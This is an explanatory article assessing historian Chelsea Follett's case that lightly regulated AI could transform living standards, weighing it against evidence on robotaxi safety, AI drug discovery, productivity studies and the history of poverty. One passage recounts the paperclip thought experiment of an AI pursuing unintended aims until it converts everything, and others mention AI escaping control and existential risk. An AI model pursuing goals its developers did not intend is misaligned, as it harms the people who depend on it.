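# Chelsea Follett's case for optimism about artificial intelligence

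## Who is Chelsea Follett, and what has she said about AI?

Chelsea Follett, who also publishes as Chelsea Olivia Follett, writes about the history of human progress and is a research fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, DC. She thinks artificial intelligence (AI) could greatly improve living standards, including health, lifespan, safety and comfort as well as income, if governments do not overregulate it. She also thinks fear of AI is probably the main obstacle now facing people who argue for innovation. She expressed this view in 2026 in *Progress is the Exception, Not the Rule*, an episode of Infinite Loops, a podcast hosted by the former quantitative investor Jim O'Shaughnessy.

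Follett came to AI from politics and history. According to her current Cato Institute staff biography, *Chelsea Follett*, she has a bachelor's degree in government and English from the College of William & Mary and a master's in foreign affairs from the University of Virginia. Forbes named her to its 30 Under 30 list for law and policy in 2018, and her articles have appeared in publications including the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Newsweek. At Cato she belongs to the Center for Global Liberty & Prosperity and works with HumanProgress.org, a Cato project that collects data on long-run changes in health, income, safety and other measures of well-being. An older Libertarianism.org biography, also titled *Chelsea Follett*, lists her as the project's managing editor, and O'Shaughnessy still introduced her that way in 2026.

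Her first book, *Centers of Progress: 40 Cities That Changed the World* (2023), examines what history's most inventive cities had in common, from ancient Athens to Hangzhou under China's Song dynasty. Most reached their creative peak in peacetime, and most had large populations, openness to trade and considerable social, intellectual and economic freedom. One example she gave O'Shaughnessy was Amsterdam in the Dutch Golden Age. Thomas Hobbes, a defender of absolute monarchy, could publish there when presses in other European cities refused to print his more radical ideas, and John Locke, whom she calls the father of liberalism, took refuge there for a time. Because the book covers only successful cities, it doesn't show how many open and tolerant cities were not especially inventive, so it is better evidence that freedom and invention often go together than that one causes the other.

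The second book, the 536-page *The Grim Old Days: An Introduction to the Preindustrial Past*, came out in October 2026. Cato gave 20 October as the release date when it took pre-orders, and Follett (2026) presented it as her new book in a Halloween blog post of the same title on 30 October. Zubrin (2026), in *Life in The Grim Old Days*, an admiring review for the magazine Quillette, describes a tour of everyday life up to the eighteenth century, from birth and childhood through food, heating, water, work and dentistry to old age and death. Much of the book is anecdote, often gruesome. One of Follett's favorites is about a temperance society in the German region of Hesse that in 1600 limited its members to fourteen glasses of wine a day.

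Follett's book about lice and bad teeth is indirectly connected to AI. She wrote it to push back against nostalgia for the distant past. She told O'Shaughnessy that she sees this nostalgia growing on both the far left and the far right, and that anxiety about digital life and the rise of AI partly feeds it.

### HumanProgress.org and its outlook

HumanProgress.org offers its data free to the public. It also runs a podcast, which Follett has hosted, and a newsletter called *Doomslayer*, whose regular "progress roundups" collect good news. At the end of 2024, Human Progress published a list of 1,066 such stories. The list helps counter the belief that everything is getting worse, but it can't be used to weigh good news against bad because it leaves out the bad.

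The project's outlook is classical liberal. Classical liberals want free speech, secure property, open trade and limited government, and they expect people who are free to experiment and exchange to solve most problems better than officials can. Cato shares this outlook and exists partly to promote it, and free markets are among its founding commitments. The newsletter reflects this commitment. An essay in Human Progress' *Doomslayer December 2025* (2026) credits the abundance of the past two hundred years in large part to people's recognition that the freedom to innovate lifts humanity out of poverty. Another, in Human Progress' *Doomslayer July 2026* (2026), defends Jeff Bezos's fortune of roughly $275 billion on the grounds that Amazon's customers and sellers chose to use the company.

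Follett told O'Shaughnessy that the project aims to help people think about which policies and institutions drive progress. Its data are therefore presented with a policy question in mind, and usually with Cato's answer to it. That doesn't make the data wrong, and someone who dislikes Cato should still take the fall in child deaths seriously. But a reader can accept HumanProgress.org's figures for child deaths while wanting more evidence for its explanation of why they fell.

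### The argument in four steps

Follett has not set out her case for AI as a formal argument. Assembled from her remarks to O'Shaughnessy, it runs like this:

1. Past innovation transformed living standards.
2. Freedom to innovate helped cause that transformation.
3. AI could continue it.
4. Fear of AI, and the overregulation that may follow from fear, could prevent it.

Follett illustrates the transformation with a personal example as well as a historical one. Her first child stopped growing normally before birth, and doctors performing an emergency caesarean found the umbilical cord wrapped four times around the baby's neck. The girl is now in first grade. Follett argues that she would probably have died in the preindustrial world, where, by Follett's account, a family could expect to lose half or more of its children before adulthood.

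In the epilogue of *The Grim Old Days*, Follett describes several rival explanations of the Industrial Revolution without telling the reader which to accept. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who sits on HumanProgress.org's advisory board, credits much of modern progress to the Enlightenment. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey, a colleague of Follett's, credits a new respect for people engaged in commerce. Others point to Europe's division into many competing states, because the ruler of a large empire had reason to fear a disruptive technology, while the ruler of a small state who refused one risked falling behind the neighbors. Follett allows that several of these explanations may be true at once. She keeps her own view out of the books, but in the interview she said that free institutions and a culture of intellectual freedom were "a key driving force". She supported this mainly by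 noting that the great change in how people lived came at about the same time as the rise of classical liberalism.

Follett does not think that progress happens by itself. She told O'Shaughnessy that most societies in history stagnated or went backwards, and that nobody can know that today's children will live better than their parents. This is her reply to critics who see complacency in any celebration of progress. Her argument about AI also depends on this point, because if living standards rose by themselves, a bad AI law would only delay the gains a little. On her reading of history, a society that blocks a major technology may permanently lose the gains it would have brought.

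The step from history to AI is the least supported part of Follett's argument. At the end of the interview, O'Shaughnessy asked which two ideas she would plant in every mind on Earth, and she chose social freedom and economic freedom. To illustrate economic freedom, she said that governments could leave AI free of overregulation and let companies build data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI systems. She said the effect on living standards could be dramatic, "perhaps beyond what we can even imagine right now". She gave no figure or date, and she did not explain how more computing power would lead to longer or easier lives. Her words "could" and "perhaps" make this a claim about what is possible, based on what earlier technologies did.

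She was more definite about the obstacles. When O'Shaughnessy asked what most hindered people who argue for progress, she answered that "the big battle is probably fear of AI". She attributed the resistance to a psychological bias against change and to incumbents, the established firms, professions or authorities that stand to lose from a new technology. She granted that some of them do lose. Economists use the term creative destruction for the process in which a new product or method enriches society while ruining some of the firms and jobs it replaces.

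Follett's position here depends largely on what counts as "overregulation", since hardly anyone favors too much regulation and people disagree about how much is too much. She didn't name any AI law she would repeal or any safeguard she would keep. Her one developed example was of rideshare companies trying to use regulation against self-driving cars, a case in which the rules protect a business from a competitor. Someone could agree with her entirely about the cars and still want the government to test powerful AI models before their release.

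### Where her views are on record

Follett has said little directly about AI, and her fullest comments come from her 2026 conversation with O'Shaughnessy, which took place while *The Grim Old Days* was still on pre-order. Most of the conversation is about the past. AI comes up near the end, when she discusses obstacles, nostalgia and, in closing, her wish for economic freedom. O'Shaughnessy shares her outlook and said so, which meant she did not have to defend her answers against objections. She cited no studies by name. The conversation is good evidence of what she thinks, but weak evidence of how she would answer a critic who raised, for example, the danger of an AI system escaping human control, because O'Shaughnessy did not ask about it.

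Her signed writing is mostly popular history and opinion. In "The Grim Truth About the 'Good Old Days'" (March 2026), she covered the same ground as the book. In "The Kids Need Optimism, Not Doom and Degrowth" (July 2025), which appears under her name in Human Progress' *Doomslayer 08 2025* (2025), she attacked degrowth, the idea that rich economies should deliberately shrink, and linked doomsday thinking to anxiety among young people. Neither piece is about AI. She told O'Shaughnessy that she would rather reach a popular audience than write only policy papers for people who already agree with her. As a result, she states her general attitude toward AI clearly but gives little of the detail that a policy paper would need.

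HumanProgress.org, on the other hand, publishes a good deal about AI. Since the start of 2025 its newsletter has covered the falling price of AI, the safety of Waymo's driverless cars and whether superintelligent machines will subjugate humanity. Human Progress' *Sitemap* (2026) lists a 2026 piece titled "Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't". The newsletter also reprinted Deseret News' *Could robot housekeepers spark new baby boom* (2025), which suggests that household robots could increase birth rates by doing some of the work of raising children. These pieces are evidence of what the newsletter's editors find worth printing, but not of what Follett thinks, because the newsletter has many contributors and editors can print essays they partly disagree with.

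Her colleagues' views also differ. In *The AI Debate*, Saul Zimet (2026) discusses existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. He concedes that AI could cause mass death, but argues that all growth in knowledge carries such dangers and that an AI strong enough to destroy humanity could probably also protect it from asteroids and other threats. Follett may agree, but she did not make this argument to O'Shaughnessy. In *The AI Future*, Kevin Frazier (2026), another Cato writer, takes a position between predictions of doom and of endless prosperity and calls for "disciplined, rights-respecting, iterative governance". Two days later, *Something Big Is Happening in AI* (Frazier and Chilson, 2026) presented AI as a huge opportunity for anyone with the courage to pursue it. Follett has said nothing that shows whether Zimet's essay on extinction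 or Frazier's call for careful governance is the better guide to the gaps in her own position.

The same caution applies to her podcast, where a guest's views could be mistaken for Follett's. In an episode that Human Progress' *How AI Could Shape the Future* (2023) presents in abridged form, the policy analyst Will Duffield answers questions about AI. He expects it to speed up the early stages of drug discovery and help ordinary people deal with tax websites and payroll software. He also thinks it will displace routine white-collar tasks such as data entry. Duffield uses a well-known thought experiment to explain misalignment, which occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Someone tells a very powerful AI to make a lot of paperclips without limiting how it may do so, and it gradually turns everything into paperclips.

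Follett was asking the questions as host, so her silence after an answer isn't evidence of whether she agreed. Hosts invite guests to hear their views, and often let a doubtful answer pass to get to the next question. She may also have objected in a part that an abridged transcript left out. The episode shows that someone had described the paperclip problem to her by 2023, but not what she thought of it.

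A claim can fairly be attributed to Follett, then, if she made it in her own voice, signed it, or endorsed that particular claim. Endorsements can be hard to judge. Late in the Infinite Loops interview, O'Shaughnessy compared AI with fire, saying that people invented fire escapes, alarms and extinguishers rather than banning it. That is an argument for safety rules as well as against prohibition, and in her next answer Follett told him that she could not agree more. But by then O'Shaughnessy had moved on to the message of her book and asked when it would be out, and she went on to discuss that message. She may have been agreeing with the fire comparison, but her answer is too ambiguous to be strong evidence of that.

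## What benefits does she expect from AI, and are they appearing?

Follett's largest and vaguest claim about AI is that more computing power and light regulation could change living standards, perhaps beyond imagining. Developers use extra computing power to train more capable models and run more copies of existing ones. This improves people's lives only when a model produces something useful, such as a safer self-driving car or a better drug, and people start using it.

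Her colleague Zimet argues that nobody can fully predict what a discovery will lead to, because predicting it would require already having the knowledge. That is a fair defense of Follett's vagueness, but it applies equally to harms and leaves nothing to check. Her more specific hopes are easier to test. Researchers have measured some of these benefits in everyday use, while others are only emerging in trials or are still forecasts.

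### Safer roads

The benefit she described most clearly is fewer road deaths. She told O'Shaughnessy that self-driving cars such as Waymo's will bring greater convenience and "much greater safety", and that the evidence already suggests a significant drop in deaths.

Self-driving software could save lives fairly directly. A self-driving car tracks its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), predicts where other road users will go and chooses a path. It doesn't drive drunk, text or fall asleep. If it crashes less often than the driver it replaces, each trip it takes over makes the roads a little safer.

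Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has published the most evidence. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers all of Waymo's driving without a person at the wheel through January 2025. It compares Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers in the same places, on the same types of road and in similar vehicles. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent. They had about 85 percent fewer crashes causing a suspected serious injury or worse, though this figure is less certain because such crashes are rare. Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the eleven types of crash examined.

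The researchers worked for Waymo, which calls for some care, though the crash records came from reports that federal regulators require. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024), by a team from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, used insurance claims instead of police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had two bodily injury claims, where average human drivers would have had about 26. Some of that difference might come from Waymo's cars being newer and better maintained than the average driver's, so the paper also compared them with recent models that have modern safety features. Waymo still had about 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers of those models.

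Follett's claim was about deaths, and neither study shows directly that self-driving cars reduce them. Americans suffer roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to have less than one fatal crash over the 56.7 million miles in the first study. A fleet needs to drive several hundred million miles before a low death count is statistically meaningful. Still, a car that has far fewer serious crashes can reasonably be expected to have fewer fatal ones, so Follett's word "likely" fits the evidence well.

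The results also come from one company, Waymo, whose cars drove mostly on city streets it had mapped in detail. Its low crash rate is weak evidence that a new competitor's cars would be safe. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, lost its permit to run driverless cars in California after one of them dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. The best evidence for the technology now comes from crash data that regulators required companies to report, so at least one kind of regulation has helped Follett's argument.

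Waymo has measurably reduced injuries where it operates, but a large fall in national road deaths is still a forecast. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, and robotaxis can prevent crashes only on the trips they replace. Cheap rides could also add traffic by drawing passengers off trains and buses, which are already very safe.

### Housework and children

Follett has also almost certainly made a longer argument about robots at home, in Human Progress' *How Robot Housekeepers Could Spark a New Baby Boom*. Deseret News first published the essay in November 2025, and it also ran on Follett's own newsletter, Past Imperfect. In *Welcome to Past Imperfect*, Follett (2025) introduced herself as someone interested in long-term trends in living standards and fertility. The essay is by a self-described techno-optimist who has more children than most people and was expecting a fourth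 with her husband. It is therefore much better evidence of Follett's views than the other AI pieces that HumanProgress.org has published.

Follett hopes that robots could help reverse falling birth rates by giving parents back the time they spend on laundry and dishes. When she wrote, American fertility had dropped below 1.6 children per woman, the lowest on record, and many governments were considering expensive programs to raise birth rates. She cites a theory that refrigerators, washing machines and vacuum cleaners helped cause the baby boom of the 1950s by reducing the time parents spent on housework.

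Follett doesn't exaggerate what household robots can do. NEO, which went on sale in 2025, needed a remote human operator for many chores and struggled to close a dishwasher in a video. She points instead to Tesla's Optimus, which can fold laundry and take out the garbage, and to the 15 percent of American households that own a robot vacuum. The vacuums show that people will buy a machine that saves them work. They are weaker evidence that a general housekeeping robot is close, because a vacuum only has to cross a floor, while a housekeeping robot must handle wet glasses and tangled clothes in an unfamiliar kitchen with small children around.

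The historical part of the argument has a serious problem. In *Did Improvements in Household Technology Cause the Baby Boom?*, Bailey and Collins (2011) compared American counties and found that births did not rise more where electricity and appliances spread faster. If anything, they rose less. The Amish, who used few modern appliances, had a baby boom too. The essay acknowledges that the cause of the boom is disputed and that household robots would not guarantee higher fertility.

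Other writers on family life doubt the link for different reasons. *Don't Let Robots Do Your Chores*, written by a parent for Pirate Wires, rejects even a perfectly safe diaper-changing machine, because changing a baby also brought moments of closeness and play. That is a good point about diapers, but it applies poorly to chores like washing dishes, which are the main subject of Follett's essay. The Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates* raises an objection that is harder to answer. Chatbots may draw some young people away from dating and marriage because they are endlessly patient and ask for nothing in return. AI could then make it easier for parents to raise a third child while making other people less likely to meet a partner and have a first.

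Saving time on housework would raise living standards even if no one had more children, and this is the stronger part of Follett's case. But the general household robot is still only a forecast, and the baby boom that depends on it is more speculative.

### Medicine and science

Follett did not name a medical or scientific use of AI to O'Shaughnessy, although her daughter's birth was her main example of what earlier medicine had done. Her podcast guest Will Duffield, in the 2023 transcript from Human Progress, hoped that AI would speed up drug discovery. Chemists traditionally make many molecules and test them one by one. A model can predict how molecules will behave, so researchers need to make only the promising ones. Duffield also described software that could tell with fair accuracy whether an iris belonged to a man or a woman, a difference no human expert knew existed. An AI that finds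 patterns people miss might find some that matter for disease.

AI has since become much better at this early work. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job that usually takes specialized biology software. Specialized models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed evidence of binding to five targets, and about 11 percent of the designs bound.

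Binding means that a protein sticks to its target molecule. Many drugs work by binding, for example to block a molecule that drives a disease, so it is a sensible first thing to test. But a protein that binds in a dish may break down in the blood, provoke the immune system, fail to reach the right tissue, or reach it and do nothing for the patient. Researchers have to test it in cells and animals, and then in people, first for safety and then for whether it works. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval.

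The benefit to medicine is emerging, and at least one promising drug designed with AI has been tested in patients. *A Generative AI-Discovered TNIK Inhibitor for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a trial of rentosertib in 71 patients with a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. After twelve weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 milliliters more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less. The trial was mainly a test of safety, and each group had fewer than twenty people, so the difference could shrink or vanish in a larger trial.

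More computing power would not shorten this process much. It can supply better drug candidates, and perhaps raise the share that succeed, but doctors must still wait to see whether patients improve. Someone who shares Follett's outlook could answer that regulators make trials slower and costlier than necessary. That may be true, but even a very permissive regulator would need to know whether the drug worked.

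AI is closer to helping patients in diagnosis. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI, software sorted mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas for radiologists. *Screening Performance and Characteristics of Breast Cancer Detected in the MASAI Trial* (Hernström et al., 2025) reports that screening with AI detected 29 percent more cancers and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. Finding more cancers isn't always good, since some would never have caused harm. The number of cancers that appear between screenings is a better measure, because it includes those radiologists missed. The trial's later results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, showed 1.55 such cancers per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference small enough to be chance. The trial has not yet shown that fewer women die when AI is used.

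The best recent evidence for science in general is a survey of 637 American and British scientists by Codreanu and colleagues (*AI in Science*, September 2026). Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 percent said it had shrunk.

A growing backlog can be a good sign, because a scientist with more ideas than time can choose the best ones. It also means that some of the hours saved have not yet led to discoveries. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes the early stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. The scientists also estimated their own time savings, and people are often poor judges of how long a job would have taken without help. Faster research is an emerging benefit in this survey, but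 any resulting improvement in people's lives would come later.

### Code and paperwork

Duffield's other examples came from office work and daily errands. He told Human Progress that GitHub's Copilot, which writes code from a description, could help a novice as a more experienced colleague might. This prediction has held up well. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports on experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company that gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers. Across nearly 5,000 developers, those with access completed about 26 percent more tasks, and the less experienced gained most. The estimate has a wide margin of error, but the direction is clear. The Copilot in those experiments mostly suggested the next few lines of code, while current coding agents can take on a whole task.

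Duffield was most excited about AI's help with tax websites and other badly designed systems. The AI reads the rules and forms, asks a few questions in plain language, and either explains what to do or does it. People with little time or education, or who speak another language at home, might gain most, since they now lose the most through missed benefits and late fees when forms are confusing.

The benefit is emerging, but its size is unknown. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance was among the most common uses of the chatbot, so people want this kind of help, but wide use doesn't show that the help was right. In 2024 the news site The Markup found that New York City's official chatbot for businesses was telling employers they could take a share of workers' tips, which is illegal. Chatbots have improved much since then, but a wrong answer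 about a tax deadline is harmful because the person asking can't easily check it.

### From tasks to the whole economy

Follett's claim is about living standards in general, so the most important test is whether gains like these together raise living standards broadly. They would do so mainly by increasing productivity, the value of what people produce in an hour of work. When productivity rises, a society can have more goods and services, more leisure, or both.

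AI often brings large gains on single tasks, as in the coding experiments. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI that suggested replies. Agents with the tool resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour. Newer and less skilled workers improved by around 30 percent, while the most experienced hardly changed.

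The gains look much smaller across a whole workforce. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, surveyed American workers in November 2024. Those who used generative AI said it saved them 5.4 percent of their working hours, or about two hours in a forty-hour week. The average saving across all workers, including the many who didn't use it, was 1.4 percent. A tool that doubles someone's speed at writing emails saves them only half an hour a week if emails take up an hour of it.

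The time workers save with AI may not raise their pay. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records of earnings and hours. Users reported average time savings of about 3 percent, but the effects on earnings and recorded hours were close to zero. Some workers may have used the time to do better work or take longer breaks, which are real gains that don't appear in payroll records.

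Company executives gave a similar picture in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed almost 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of their firms used AI, yet more than 80 percent reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, a welcome gain but far short of a change beyond imagining.

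AI's benefits could well exceed these numbers. The numbers mostly describe the chatbots and coding assistants of 2023 to 2025, which were much weaker than the agents companies can buy now, and firms need time to reorganize their work around a new tool. Productivity statistics also leave out much of what Follett means by living standards. If a driverless car prevents a crash, the passenger is better off, but nobody pays for a hospital stay or a car repair, so measured output may fall.

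Follett's prediction of dramatic change depends on more than better technology. AI has produced large gains on particular tasks, but the gains emerging across the whole economy are modest. For the economy to change as much as those tasks have, AI would also have to speed up the slow parts of work, including the clinical trials, inspections and construction that now delay everything else.

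## What does the history of living standards show about AI?

Follett expects far greater benefits from AI than anyone has measured so far, and her main reason is history. Her argument has three steps, and each needs different evidence. Long-run records of deaths and incomes are enough to establish whether living standards rose. To show that freedom helped cause the rise, she would need to compare freer and less free societies and separate freedom from other possible causes, such as cheap coal or public sanitation. The claim that AI will extend the rise is a forecast, so it needs a reason to expect AI to work like the earlier technologies that raised living standards.

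### The preindustrial baseline

Follett thinks many people judge the present against a past that never existed. She told Jim O'Shaughnessy that the present has problems, and that it looks bad beside an imagined world of leisured peasants and loving families. She wants people to compare it with how their ancestors actually lived. In a November 2025 essay for Big Think, which Human Progress republished, she argued that seven evils often blamed on the Industrial Revolution, including bad housing, poor food and child labor, were all older than the factories. Poor families sent children to work at four or five. In the 1740s, pedestrians in London often had to get around props that kept houses from falling down. She conceded that conditions in the industrial era fell short of modern standards, but so did earlier conditions.

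Her evidence varies in quality. She relied on William Manchester for the claim that preindustrial Europe averaged a famine every four years, and medievalists harshly criticized his popular book about the Middle Ages. Her evidence about peasant leisure is stronger. The common belief that medieval peasants worked only 150 days a year comes from an early estimate by the economic historian Gregory Clark, who later raised it to about 300, compared with about 260 for a modern full-time job. Clark's revised figure is also uncertain, because few medieval records show how many days anyone worked in a year.

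Comparing modern life with preindustrial life is a good way to decide whether to regret industrialization, but it is less useful for deciding what to do about AI, because that choice is between different ways of developing the technology. Someone can be glad not to live in 1700 and still think a slower or more closely supervised rollout of AI would leave people better off than a fast one.

### How much has life improved?

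Follett's leading example of progress is child survival, and historians largely support her account of how many children once died. Our World in Data, which averages many historical studies, finds that about a quarter of infants died in their first year and about half of all children before the end of puberty. ACOUP's *Collections* (2025), a series on a history blog with no connection to Cato, describes this pattern as universal through the 1700s. Today about 4.6 percent of the world's children die before age fifteen.

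The United Nations usually tracks the under-five mortality rate, the probability that a newborn will die before its fifth birthday. According to UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026), the rate fell by 60 percent between 1990 and 2024, to roughly 37 deaths per thousand births, though 4.9 million children under five still died in 2024. The decline is even larger over a longer period. Bangladesh's rate was 565 per thousand at the end of the nineteenth century, according to Freethink's *How child mortality fell from 40% to 3.7% in 200 years*, and is now about 30.

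Life expectancy at birth is the average number of years that newborns would live if the death rates in their year of birth never changed. The historian James Riley put it at about 29 years for the world in 1800, and the UN's *World Population Prospects* (2024) put it at 73.3 in 2024. Follett correctly told O'Shaughnessy that adults also live longer than they used to, although many people assume that the whole increase comes from fewer deaths in childhood. A sixty-year-old is more likely to reach seventy than in the past, and a seventy-year-old is more likely to reach eighty.

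Extreme poverty now means living on less than $3 per person per day, according to Mahler's *Extreme Poverty* (2026). The World Bank states this line in 2021 dollars and adjusts it for price differences between countries. It estimates that the number of people below the line fell from around 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, or from more than four in ten people to about one in ten. The UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* gives 826 million for 2026. Small differences like this are normal because the current year's figure is a projection. The World Bank corrected its own projection two days after publishing it in March, according to its *Data Updates* (2026).

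Poverty before the twentieth century is much harder to measure. Household surveys cover most of the developing world only from about the 1980s. For 1820, the economists François Bourguignon and Christian Morrisson (2002) combined rough reconstructions of national income with assumptions about its distribution, and concluded that 84 percent of humanity was extremely poor. Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel (2023) object that such estimates miss the food, fuel and housing that people obtained without paying, such as from common land. Using records of wages, height and mortality, they argue that extreme poverty was not normal before capitalism and that colonial rule made it worse in many places. Even modern counts depend heavily on the method. One revision to the World Bank's poverty line added about 200 million people, and another in 2005 added 400 million, according to The India Forum's *Oops!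 ... The World Bank Did it Again*.

Follett's best reply is that the evidence on medieval child deaths doesn't depend on disputed price estimates. Burial registers and skeletons show that childhood was extremely dangerous almost everywhere. Sullivan and Hickel also accept that life improved greatly in the twentieth century, so it is safe to say that living standards rose, even if nobody knows exactly how many people were poor in 1820. Their deeper disagreement with Follett is about who or what deserves the credit.

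### Did freedom cause the rise?

The explanations of the Industrial Revolution in Follett's epilogue concern ideas, commerce and competing states. Economic historians also take seriously an explanation based on prices. Robert Allen argues in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) that British employers had to pay unusually high wages but could buy coal very cheaply, so a machine that burned coal to save labor was profitable in Britain when it would have lost money in France or India. If Allen is right, even a completely free French inventor would have had little reason to build one.

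Zubrin argues in his review of Follett's book that people began to escape preindustrial misery long before the steam engine. That would fit her account better than Allen's, because changes in ideas and institutions could have started the escape before coal-powered machines spread. But trade, printing and empire also came before steam, so an early start would not show that freedom was the cause.

Freethink dates the steady decline in child mortality to the early 1900s, well over a century after Britain began to industrialize. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) credits sanitary, regulatory and medical advances for the very low rates in the United States and Britain today. Private inventors and scientists supplied many of the ideas, but city governments built sewers and made dairies sell safer milk. Freedom to innovate could have been necessary for this progress but not sufficient.

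China is a harder case for Follett. Life expectancy there rose from about 40 in 1949 to about 65 in 1980, under a dictatorship that allowed neither economic nor intellectual freedom and caused a famine that killed tens of millions. A defender of Follett can fairly answer that China was mostly applying medical knowledge discovered in freer societies, and that incomes rose quickly only after the government allowed markets. The World Bank attributes most of the fall in world poverty since 1990 to growth in East and South Asia, where China and India had both opened their economies.

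The Chinese record therefore supports the case for economic freedom much better than the case for free speech, but Follett wants both and usually treats them as one cause. Her view is most plausible for new discoveries, since an unfree country can import a vaccine more easily than it can produce a steady supply of scientists willing to contradict their superiors.

### Time prices and the falling cost of AI

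Follett's colleagues Marian Tupy, who edits HumanProgress.org, and Gale Pooley, an economist, use time prices to measure progress in everyday goods. On the website of their book Superabundance, they define a time price as the money price of something divided by the buyer's hourly income, which gives the number of hours the buyer must work to afford it.

Suppose a good costs $10 and a worker earns $20 an hour, so she must work 30 minutes to buy it. Years later it costs $12 and she earns $40 an hour, so she must work 18 minutes. The money price has risen by 20 percent, but the time price has fallen by 40 percent. Thirty minutes of her work used to buy one unit of the good and now buys about 1.67. Tupy and Pooley would say that the good has become 67 percent more abundant for her.

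The method captures both rising wages and falling prices, and it avoids arguments about how to adjust for inflation. Tupy and Pooley applied it to 18 datasets covering hundreds of goods and services over two centuries. In all of them, the amount an hour of work could buy grew faster than the population did. They conclude that an additional person, on average, creates more value than they consume, provided that people are free to think, trade and invest. The price data support the idea that goods became more abundant, but they can't show that freedom was the reason.

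A time price also depends on whose wage is used. Human Progress' *Six reasons why time is better than money for measuring resource abundance* notes that analysts can choose among several hourly incomes, and counts this as an advantage. But the choice can also hide losses. If another worker still earned $20 an hour when the good reached $12, his time price would have risen from 0.5 to 0.6 hours. Someone without a job has no wage from which to calculate a time price.

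Pooley (2025) applied this way of thinking to AI in *AI Just Got 90 to 99.99 Percent Cheaper*. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released a model that Pooley said matched the leading American systems. He put its cost at $5 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic had been spending $100 million or more to train theirs. A 95 percent drop, he wrote, means you get "20 for the price of one". He added that the cost of training a system to recognize images had fallen from $1,112.64 in 2017 to $4.59 in 2021.

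Pooley did not divide these costs by a wage, so they are money costs rather than time prices. The falls are so steep that including wages would hardly change the result. DeepSeek's $5 million is a bigger problem, because it covered only the final training run and left out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of chips. DeepSeek is also an awkward example for Pooley's conclusion that human beings can create unlimited resources if they have the freedom to innovate, because its engineers work in a one-party state that censors their chatbot.

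Pooley was right about the direction, and customers have benefited too. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* announced an 80 percent cut in the price of the GPT-5.6 Luna model, to $0.20 per million input tokens. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word. For someone earning $40 an hour, the time price of a million input tokens fell from 90 seconds of work to 18.

Cheaper computing does not necessarily improve lives as cheaper light clearly did. Long before *Superabundance*, the economist William Nordhaus calculated the price of light in hours of work. Light that took more than five hours of work to buy in 1800 took less than a second in 1992. Cheaper light let people read, cook and walk home safely after dark. People want light more or less for itself, but most want tokens only for whatever an AI does with them, which might be to produce a correct diagnosis or spam emails.

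Companies have often responded to cheaper tokens by buying many more of them. Fortune (2026) reported that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months, then capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee. Economists use the term "Jevons paradox" for cases where greater efficiency leads people to use more of something in total. Pooley quoted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, celebrating the paradox as a sign that AI would spread. Greater use would be a good sign if it were worth what it cost. The Stanford professor Chris Potts discussed the possibility of "tokenflation", in which token use grows faster than the measurable value it produces, on TWIML AI Podcast's *Do AI Tokenomics Matter More Than Model Benchmarks?* (2026).

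*Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the physics and economics of AI, adds that cheap computation makes it possible to answer more questions but doesn't determine which ones are worth asking. Tupy and Pooley's method would be better used to track the things people want from AI. If a cleaner had to work ten hours in 2020 for good legal advice and only one hour in 2030, her life would have improved in a way the price of tokens can't measure.

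### "The exception, not the rule"

Recent figures support Follett's warning that progress can stall or reverse. UNICEF reports that under-five mortality fell by 3.9 percent a year from 2000 to 2015, but by only 1.5 percent a year since. The UN reports that the share of people in extreme poverty has dropped by just three percentage points since 2015. Mahler finds that more than half of the world's poor live in countries where poverty is increasing, often because of conflict and weak governance. Countries can lose progress from too little effective government as well as from too much regulation.

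This pessimism about history makes her optimism conditional and weakens the simplest argument for AI, that technology has always made life better and will do so again. If progress is "the exception, not the rule", as she told O'Shaughnessy, most of history is no reason to expect it. She has to argue that today's societies still have whatever made the last two centuries unusual, and that AI will benefit from it. She answers that the outcome depends on people's choices, above all on whether they protect freedom.

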